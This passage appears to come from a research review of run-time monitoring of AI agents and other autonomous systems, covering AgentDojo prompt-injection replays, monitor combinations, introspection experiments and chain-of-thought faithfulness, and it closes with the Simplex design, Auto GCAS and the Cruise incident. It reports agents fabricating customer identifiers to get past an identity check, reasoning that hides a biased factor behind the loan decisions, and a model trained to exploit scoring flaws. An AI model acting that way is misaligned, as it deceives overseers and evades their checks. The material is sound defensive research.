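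The review rates the certainty of its evidence on GRADE, a four-level scale. Seven of its nine main claims, including the translation figures and the favourable results for AgentSpec and ProbGuard, get the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that the true value is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The reviewers started each claim at "High" and marked it down for weaknesses, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low". Even so, none of the nine claims kept the "High" rating. One person chose the studies for the review, and a later check found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed.

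In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, a research proposal without experiments, Ferrando (2025) proposes that language models and monitors should support each other. The monitor would guard the model's output, while the model would draft specifications for people and formal tools to check, and predict likely events. For instance, a model trained on driving logs could predict that a car will brake after a pedestrian appears near a crossing. The monitor could use this prediction to estimate the risk of a violation sooner. The system would return to ordinary monitoring if the predictions proved unreliable, but this safeguard works only if the system can recognise a bad prediction before acting on it. Ferrando also warns that querying a language model may take too long for a car or a surgical robot.

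### Replaying recorded attacks

Some benchmarks publish recordings of agents at work, so researchers can test a monitor without rerunning an agent. Kekatos and colleagues used recordings from AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. They wrote five general rules and used the monitor MonPoly to check the recordings against them. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration.

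The rules raised alarms in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) on an agent based on GPT-4o, and in 36 of the agent's 123 benign runs (29.3%). In about half of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, which would leave time to intervene. But attacks are presumably rare in normal use. If one run in 100 were a successful attack and these rates held, only about one in 42 flagged runs would be a successful attack. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules might help people decide which runs to review, but shouldn't block actions automatically.

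The high false-alarm rate comes largely from the recordings. In each AgentDojo run, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. The user has no chance to approve anything, so every risky action counts as unapproved, and the rules only detect types of action, as a list of keywords would. In the banking tasks, where honest users also ask the agent to send money, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but raised alarms in 79.2% of benign runs.

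The recordings have no timestamps either, so a rule such as "the user must have consented in the last 24 hours" can't be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly handles such a rule. MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours.

One study examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench to find out whether approvals are simply hard to record. τ-bench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of these runs, but in only 3 of 483 runs from STAC, a collection of attacks that spread the harm over several calls. Because τ-bench contains no attacks, it can't be used to measure a detection rate. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be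 a much better test of these monitors.

When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about money with the more specific rule about known payees on the existing recordings, false alarms fell from 11 to 6 in 25 benign banking runs. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The benign sample is tiny, but across 700 benign banking runs with various models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms. Any rule about history is only as reliable as the trace, so engineers also have to protect the records from tampering and check where they came from.

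Errors in the monitoring software probably don't explain these results, because MonPoly, the formally verified VeriMon and the separately developed DejaVu all raised alarms in the same 347 runs of the STAC attacks. Such monitors can't judge the meaning of text, however. In the R-Judge collection, where harm often lies in what the agent writes, such as unsafe advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

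### Several monitors on one agent

AgenticRV can run different monitors together to cover different kinds of harm. Ferrando tested this on a simulated agent that responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor required an approval within the last six steps and a backup checkpoint within the last three before the agent could repair a system. It also blocked any report labelled as secret. A second monitor read each report's text and destination but had no information about approvals.

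The test contained 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe:

| Active monitors | Unsafe calls that ran | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The temporal monitor missed a report sent to a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor caught both, and it caught the mislabeled one because it read the text instead of relying on the label. However, it missed a repair made without approval and another made with an approval that was too old.

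A script chose all 34 calls, so the experiment shows that the two monitors can work together but does not measure how often a language model would make such requests. Ferrando also ran a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once in each of four scenarios. In these runs, which serve only as illustrations, the monitor blocked the intended calls.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors in a simulated military staff office, where an agent arranges medical evacuations. The agent might request protected medical status for an aircraft, plan a route across the front line, amend the cargo list and then send the aircraft across. Each action is permissible by itself, but if the amended list mentions ammunition, the flight misuses its protected status. To catch this, the system must combine the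 aircraft's position, the earlier grant of protected status and the wording of the cargo list, so one monitor covers locations, another the order and timing of events, and a third the text.

The group wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate runs for the evacuation agent:

| Monitoring | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Per-call rules | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
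| Any one of the three monitors | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Best pair of monitors | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, refusing doubtful cases | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

If the system refers doubtful cases to a person instead of refusing them, one attack in nine gets past the automatic block. The full system made no errors in 400 further runs with randomly varied details.

The perfect score is limited evidence because the group designed the attacks against its own rules, and it acknowledges that such a test favors the system. The group also wrote its own version of the per-call rules, so the table doesn't show how AgentSpec would have performed. The text monitor searches only for words on a fixed list, so it can miss a prohibited cargo described in other words.

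An audit of the system found that three tools could put a medical record in a new location without passing the location check. The rules were correct, but they didn't cover every route to the forbidden result, and covering every route is the first of Ferrando's conditions for guaranteed prevention. The group closed the gaps and added an automatic test for them.

### What blocking does to the task

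After a monitor blocks a call, the agent still has a task to finish, and its next attempt may be no safer. In a τ-bench study by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the safe success rate (tasks completed correctly and within the rules) stayed below 5% in most settings. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, including making up customer identifiers to get past an identity check. The monitor blocked these attempts too, the agents made up more identifiers, and the task got stuck.

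A check that blocks 94% of unsafe actions can still let a violation through in many tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten unsafe attempts during each task, and each has an independent 6% chance of getting through. The chance that all ten are blocked is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%, so about 46 of every 100 tasks would include a violation. The other 54 would count as safe successes only if the agent also completed them correctly. If it completed only five, the safe success rate would be 5%.

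Dantas and colleagues call the gap a "verifier tax", but a low safe success rate doesn't by itself show that blocking caused it. To measure the effect of blocking, we'd have to compare the rate with that of the same agents running without a monitor. The study used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, which might have completed few tasks safely even without one.

The evacuation study by Kekatos and colleagues does allow such a comparison. They ran a scripted planner through 400 simulated missions in which it had to deliver a casualty's record quickly. The planner had no information about the release rules.

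| Result | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that broke a rule | 308 | 0 |
| Missions that delivered the record | 400 | 340 |
| Missions that delivered it and broke no rule | 92 | 340 |
| Safe success rate | 92/400 = 23% | 340/400 = 85% |

Blocking raised the safe success rate from 23% to 85%, though it lowered the delivery rate from 100% to 85%. In the 60 missions that failed, the planner couldn't reach any facility that the rules allowed, so it was right to give up.

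This planner responded to a refusal much more sensibly than the agents on τ-bench did. Its programmers had told it to try the next facility if the destination was wrong and to request permission if it was missing. It typically needed only two extra calls. The same group tested Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 missions in each condition. When an attacker had planted an instruction, the model reached a forbidden result in 6 of 12 missions without blocking and in none with it. If blocking made no difference, all six would fall in the missions without blocking less than 1% of the time. But the monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission when there was no attack, compared with 2.4 when there was one. The group gives no delivery rate for these missions, so we can't calculate a safe success rate for the language model.

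A check can also help the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues also review, rules out forbidden tool calls while the model is still generating them, so that the model produces a permitted call instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that the effect of enforcement on task completion depends heavily on what the agent can do after a refusal. To explain this, Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that models rarely meet refusals in training, so each block puts them in an unfamiliar situation where further mistakes become more likely.

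They also suggest that ProbGuard avoids the problem because it warns a person instead of blocking. The household results don't support this. In those tests ProbGuard prompted the agent again or halted it, and the agent completed fewer tasks either way.

The verifier tax has a "Very Low" certainty rating because it is based on one study of one benchmark, with no confidence interval for either the 94% or the 5% figure. The claim that enforcement can achieve 100% compliance, which is based on Agent-C and AgentSpec, has the same rating.

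## Experiments on language models that monitor themselves

A language model has no stored intentions for a program to look up, but it will readily answer when asked what it is trying to do, why, and whether that breaks a rule. If those answers were reliable, they would provide a run-time check that needs little computation.

The three questions require different abilities. A model has to report an internal state to describe what it is trying to do, identify the factors that actually changed its choice to explain that choice, and detect its own errors to judge whether it has broken a rule. A model could do well at one and badly at the others, so researchers test them separately.

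### Planting a concept and asking about it

Nobody can grade a report about an internal state without knowing what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by putting a known state into the model himself. (The work first appeared in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

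A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey's test uses them as follows:

1. He records the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same request about other words. The difference, called a concept vector, roughly represents bread.
2. He tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
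3. In some trials he adds the bread vector to the activations while the model processes the question and answers it. In the others he adds nothing.
4. A second model grades the answer, which passes only if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before using the word.

The last requirement exists because a model that has started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

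With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and the model did not say "yes" any more often, so the vectors don't simply push it towards agreeing. In one of the stranger failures, the model was given the vector for "ocean", denied detecting anything, and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

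Two other groups ran the test on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts on two very large models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 on a smaller one:

| Model | Claims a detection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
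| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The settings differ, so the table doesn't rank the models. The first two rows also leave out incoherent answers, which strong injections often produce.

All three models detected injections much more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the real one was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Even a correct name doesn't show that a model detected the concept, because injecting a bread vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has detected anything.

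Their controls also exposed false claims that Lindsey's simpler questions would have missed. At one setting where Qwen did well, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and claimed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Both rates were well below the rate at which it reported real injections. At many other layers, though, Qwen reported an injection in another model as readily as in itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds that the yes-or-no test is confounded in small models, because an injection can also shift their answers towards "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

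Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, made the test harder by removing the vector before asking the question, so that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to rely on traces left from an earlier turn of the conversation. The probability that it would answer "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, which is practically no detection. After the group added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. A tester who used only the plain question would have missed information that was already in the model.

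### An alarm for anything unusual

An injection makes a model's state unusual, so in Lindsey's trials "someone changed my activations" and "something here is odd" are always true together. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding trials in which they changed only the text, telling the model just before the question that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

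Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but in the new trials they often reported an injected thought when their activations hadn't been changed. Singh and colleagues then asked the models to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt, and neither. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The group concludes that passing the original test doesn't show that models can introspect, though it doesn't rule out that they can.

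They couldn't run their version on the Claude models Lindsey used, which may do better. Lindsey has some evidence that they would, from another experiment in which he injected an unrelated word while Opus 4.1 read a sentence. The model could name the word and copy the sentence correctly, so it could keep the injected concept separate from the text, at least when the question told it which to report.

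An alarm that responds to anything unusual would still be somewhat useful as a run-time check, as Cimatti and colleagues' "out of model" verdict is. But the question "what am I trying to do?" is mostly about normal operation, when such an alarm would not sound.

### The part of a state that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect that a small change at one layer has on the model's final layer:

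*J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)*

The average covers a thousand varied texts and all later positions in each. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's usual step for turning final activations into words gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging picks out what the model *could* say in many contexts, not just what it is about to say in this one.

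In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component with the one for rugby and changed nothing else, the model answered "rugby". The model's report therefore depended on that component, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

They then split concept vectors like Lindsey's into the part that the lens picks up and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when a swap of the same size was made in the remainder. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore has little direct influence on what it reports.

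That remainder can still influence behaviour. In another test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, and supplied one. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question was about the part of speech. The model had used grammatical information without putting it into a reportable form. A self-report could therefore leave out a cause of the model's behaviour without any attempt to hide it.

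An outside monitor could read the lens directly instead of relying on the model's self-report. In a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". This is the closest method so far to reading a BDI agent's intentions, but it yields a list of words rather than the propositions a BDI agent stores. The word "leverage", for example, might refer to the model's own plan or to a character in an email it has just read, so a monitor could not evaluate a formula about the agent's intentions from that word alone. The basic lens also misses concepts that the model's vocabulary splits into several pieces.

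### Stated reasons and the factors that changed the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. One way to test this is to change a single fact, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the reasoning cites that fact.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about job applications, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the first application, but found that good credit outweighed the same ratio when approving the second. Neither response cited religion.

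One flipped decision proves little, because some decisions flip in the opposite direction. But across 2,500 applications, applicants from minority religions had an approval rate 3.7 percentage points higher, or about 92 extra approvals, which would be very unlikely by chance. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. That low figure may exaggerate how often the model omitted a real reason, because religion didn't cause any flips that came from ordinary variation between runs, and the model was right not to cite it in those cases. Most of the other effects were also small, typically 3 to 5 points in hiring, and about a third had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

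Other studies plant a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In one such study, reported in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time across 445 logic puzzles. A monitor calibrated on harmful hints would greatly overestimate how much the model discloses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a person who checks a friend's answer may present only the proof, without mentioning the friend, and the proof may still be why they believe the answer. The objection is weaker for the loans, where the finances stayed the same and only their interpretation changed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning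 on naturally worded prompts, so the problem does not depend on planted hints.

The best case for stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, here another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

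*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own criteria that an outsider lacks.

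Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men. Four men died both times, so the choice seems to have depended on sex rather than on the principle.

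The results on loans and on prediction are compatible. Ignoring a factor with a 3.7-point effect would rarely lead an observer to a wrong prediction, so an explanation that omitted it could still score highly. Explanations can describe a model's main criteria fairly well and still omit minor ones. These omissions matter more in a safety check, because a violation may be rare and may depend on something that hardly ever affects the outcome.

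### Fluency and verification

The explainer in Luckcuck and colleagues' design looks up the reasons for a decision. A language model instead generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing plausible words one after another. Its training on human writing includes many examples of what a good reason sounds like, so it can write equally convincing explanations for a rejected loan and an approved one.

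A model can describe itself accurately without examining itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model", which it learned in training and would repeat whatever its internal state. He requires that a report change when the state it describes changes. By that standard, injecting concepts into models has verified only small parts of their answers. One model correctly detected the concept "dust" but added that the concept had an artificial prominence in its processing, which the experiment cannot confirm.

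Verifying a model's stated reason for a decision requires changing the relevant input and running the model again. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's debts, an engineer can lower the debts and check whether the model still refuses. This takes extra runs and a second component to compare the results, so the assurance comes from the comparison rather than the explanation. Reading the output more closely is no substitute, because Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that strategic deliberation can appear in a model's internal representations when it isn't explicit in the output.

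### Detecting one's own errors

Lindsey also tested whether a model can distinguish what it meant to write from text someone else inserted as its reply. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", in a reply from Opus 4.1, and in the next turn the model described the word as an accident. When he repeated the trial but injected the bread vector into the activations that came before the inserted reply, the model described the word as intentional.

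The conversation was the same in both trials, so the model was using its earlier internal state rather than only checking whether "bread" fitted the conversation. This is roughly what a BDI agent does when it compares an action with its intention. But altering the earlier state can defeat the check. When Lindsey did this, the model approved an output it hadn't chosen, much as the rubble robot approves a lift based on a false belief.

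The Jacobian lens has shown other signs of self-monitoring. When the researchers made Claude begin a reply that went against its preferences, the lens showed "but". It showed "damn" when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid. The lens also showed that the model recognized a bug in code and a planted instruction in search results. These examples are suggestive, but they don't establish how often such a signal accompanies an error or leads the model to correct it.

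*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. When the researchers used the answer key to tell it which answers to revise, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Part of that gain came from the key, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right.

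Those figures are out of date. Developers have since trained models to recheck their steps as they reason, and current models solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-4 could. The difference between the two conditions still matters, because the answer key contained information that the model lacked. A failed software test or a monitor's refusal can also give an agent information it lacks. When the same model rechecks its own work, it gets no outside evidence and may repeat the original mistake.

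A model that grades its own work can also be biased towards that work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own summaries from those of other writers. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries through training, the more strongly it preferred them, so hiding the author's name may not remove the bias. These models are old too, but an engineer can easily test a new one by having it grade its own work and another model's, then comparing both sets of grades with human judges' grades.

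### Whether self-report improves with capability

The optimistic reading is that models can already partly report on themselves and are getting better at it. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best. Several generations of Claude have followed them.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds that models detect more than they report. In Gemma, some internal features respond to an injection and suppress others that would produce a default "no". The study traces this circuit to the later stage of training, in which a model learns to prefer some answers to others. Before that stage, Gemma claimed a detection about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. Afterwards, it raised no false alarms but was also reluctant to claim any detection. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms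 from zero to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training data, with no meaningful rise in false alarms.

However, the trend with capability is weak without the two best models. Lindsey found no strong relation among the other Claude models, and Mayne and colleagues found none between size and faithfulness among commercial models. Self-report is also sensitive to background text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the explanatory document that helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model so much reduced the accuracy of the larger Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. An engineer could not rely on an error rate measured with one prompt after the background text changed, and the text an agent reads changes all the time.

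Training might make the reports more consistent, but Singh and colleagues caution that it may give a model a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. A model that learns to report injected words may not have learned to report a goal it acquired on its own, which is the state a safety check would most need to detect.

Even Gemma's improved rates would cause problems in practice. If one run in 100 contained a foreign concept, a 63.8% detection rate and a 7.3% false alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in 12 was real, and more than a third of the foreign concepts would go unreported. An operator might reasonably pause an agent that reports a problem with itself, but would have very little reason to let an agent continue just because it reports no problem.

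## The record of run-time checks in deployed systems

An operator who can't rely on a controller's self-reports can still add a second, simpler controller as a backup. Fighter aircraft and robotaxis routinely operate with such backups, so there are records of what happened when the backups took over, including cases where they caused harm.

### The Simplex design

In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system as long as a trusted backup could still rescue it. A simple monitor gives control to the backup just before a rescue would become impossible. Engineers then need proofs only about the monitor and the backup, even if the complex controller is a neural network.

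Call a state *recoverable* if the backup, starting from there, would keep the system safe. The monitor applies one rule at every check:

*if the complex controller could leave the recoverable states before the next check, switch now*

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at its top speed of 10 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The drone needs *v*²/2*a*, or 10 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can travel another metre between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup when the wall is 11 metres away. If the threshold were 10 metres, the drone could be only about 9 metres from the wall by the time the monitor switched.

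*A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, describes a version of this design for aircraft, called run-time assurance, which the standards body ASTM International has published. Engineers using it have to consider whether the monitor and the recovery functions cover every critical task, since the drone's brakes, for instance, don't help when its battery runs out.

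### How Auto GCAS decides to take over

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to US fighter aircraft, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller. It guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Some of these pilots are disoriented or concentrating on something else, and others have fainted in a hard turn. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, cite research that puts the total incapacitation after such a faint at 28 seconds. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, so the system has to fly the aircraft itself:

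1. It combines the aircraft's position and motion with a model of how the aircraft performs and a stored map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain below, plus a safety buffer.
4. If waiting any longer would take the path into the buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
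5. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot resumes control. The pilot can also override the system.

Steps 2 to 4 are the Simplex test, since they ask whether the backup could still save the aircraft if it took over later.

A system that took over earlier would be safer in any single dive, but pilots would hate it because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose. The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense given how people respond to irritating safety devices. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) point out that general aviation operators often ignore or switch off terrain warnings that sound too readily.

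Altunkaya and Ozkol give a precise definition of an intervention that is not a nuisance. It has two conditions:

- *The smallest height above the terrain during the recovery equals the buffer.* If the aircraft clears the ground by more than that, the system acted too soon.
- *At least one control input stays at its maximum until the closest point.* If the system pulls up gently, the pilot may feel that there was time to wait and pull harder.

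The force of the pull matters because it determines how late the system can act. For a dive at angle *γ* and speed *v*, a pull of *n* g loses roughly this much height before the aircraft is level:

*height lost ≈ v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)*

In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 210 metres of altitude if it pulls out at 5 g and about 850 metres at 2 g, leaving out the time needed to roll upright. A system limited to 2 g would therefore have to take over about 640 metres higher, where a competent pilot might still be in control.

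Autopilots in light aircraft generally command less than 2 g, but this does not necessarily rule out Auto GCAS, because light aircraft are slower. At 60 metres per second, pulling out of the same dive at 2 g loses only about 50 metres of altitude. LeClair and colleagues also found in early flight tests that a system could manage with much less force than expected if it could choose between several escape routes.

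The proposed design limits the damage a faulty backup could do. The collision software sends its commands through the ordinary autopilot, which moves the controls only at normal rates whatever command it receives, so a single fault in the software can't suddenly move the controls to their limits. The faulty software could still steer the aircraft towards a hill, so the pilot needs a way to disconnect it.

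### Counting the saves

By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If later use resembled those tests, we could be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 recoveries. The tests don't fully resemble later use, because test pilots are conscious and fly at the ground deliberately.

The Air Force began using the system in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier announcement from the laboratory listed one fewer of each and gave July 2020 as the date of the latest confirmed save. The manufacturer counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The laboratory's newer count and the manufacturer's are both undated, so they may differ only because the web pages were last updated at different times.

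Some Auto GCAS saves are hard to dispute. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a meeting between the engineers who tested the system and a trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16. Nobody in that aircraft could pull up until the system acted.

Others depend on what the pilot would have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* compares three incidents in F-22s, which use a simpler version with a minimum altitude set by the pilot:

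| Incident | What the system did | Air Force Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, 2016 | sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered at 1,430 feet | save | not confirmed |
| Alaska, 2020 | took over from a disoriented pilot who was upside down in a dive | save | save |
| Pacific, 2021 | took over in a steep dive during combat practice | save | not confirmed |

In the 2016 case, the Safety Center argues that the pilot was unaware of the dive and would probably have gone through the floor or hit the water without the alert. That is plausible, but nobody can observe the same flight without the alert. Lockheed Martin told the magazine that it follows a different Defense Department office, which had analysed all three incidents and accepted only one. It also lacked the data for its usual analysis.

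Altunkaya and Ozkol cite a projection that Auto GCAS would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the rest of the F-16's service life. The manufacturer's count has already passed both numbers, and the F-16 is still in service. The published totals are not enough to determine whether the projection was too cautious or the count has been generous.

The saves alone can't confirm the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, because we'd also need the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Twelve saves and no such crashes would mean a success rate of 100%, while twelve saves and three crashes would mean 80%. Even the lower rate would justify the system, and the Air Force is still extending it. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports continuing upgrades to F-16s, and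 the US Navy plans to install the system on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Monitoring unmanned aircraft in flight

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to notice that something is wrong, so its monitors have to cover more than the ground. Schirmer and colleagues describe R2U2, a monitoring system that its developers first designed for NASA's Swift, an electric research aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. They took its requirements from NASA and Federal Aviation Administration documents. One flight rule is:

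*always ( command = takeoff → within 40 seconds, altitude ≥ 600 feet )*

R2U2 feeds its verdicts on such rules into a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, to estimate the condition of the aircraft. The rule checker and the network both run on a programmable chip. Other requirements compare instruments with each other, which helps when a monitor shares the controller's false beliefs. If an aircraft's accelerometer shows it speeding up while its measured speed stays the same, at least one of the two readings is wrong.

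The German Aerospace Center (DLR) uses a monitoring language called RTLola, which works with measurements instead of yes-or-no facts. An RTLola monitor can compute the average altitude over each second and raise an alarm if it differs from the previous average by more than five metres. DLR's researchers sort such checks into five levels, from single components up to the whole operation. They explain the top level with the example of a drone that fails and falls to the ground once every thousand hours. The aircraft is unsafe, but flying it could be safe if it stayed over unpopulated land. The important monitor is then a geofence, which checks that the drone stays inside its permitted area, and even a drone in perfect condition can leave that area.

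*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) reports that DLR's flight tests confirmed that run-time monitors are effective, both for the operation as a whole and for machine-learning components. Flight tests fall somewhere between laboratory trials and a field record, because the aircraft and the weather are real but the engineers choose when to fly and which failures to provoke.

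Records of run-time checks are also short. LeClair and colleagues tested NASA's collision avoidance software in a light aircraft on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The software avoided the terrain when the team re-created real accidents, and the team describes its nuisance rate as low, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies. Even if an improved version flew another 61.3 hours without a dangerous fault, the true rate could still be as high as one fault every 20 hours. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2019, so a test programme of this size can't establish that a backup prevents more accidents than it causes. Establishing that would take a far longer record or an argument from the design.

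### A fallback after a misjudged collision

Pulling up takes an aircraft away from nearly everything it could hit, but a car on a city street has no manoeuvre as reliably safe.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software then had to decide what kind of collision had happened, because a car should usually move out of traffic after a minor scrape but must not move if a person is underneath it.

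Cruise explained the outcome in a recall report to the US road safety regulator that November. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise changed the software on 950 vehicles to make them stay in place after a similar crash.

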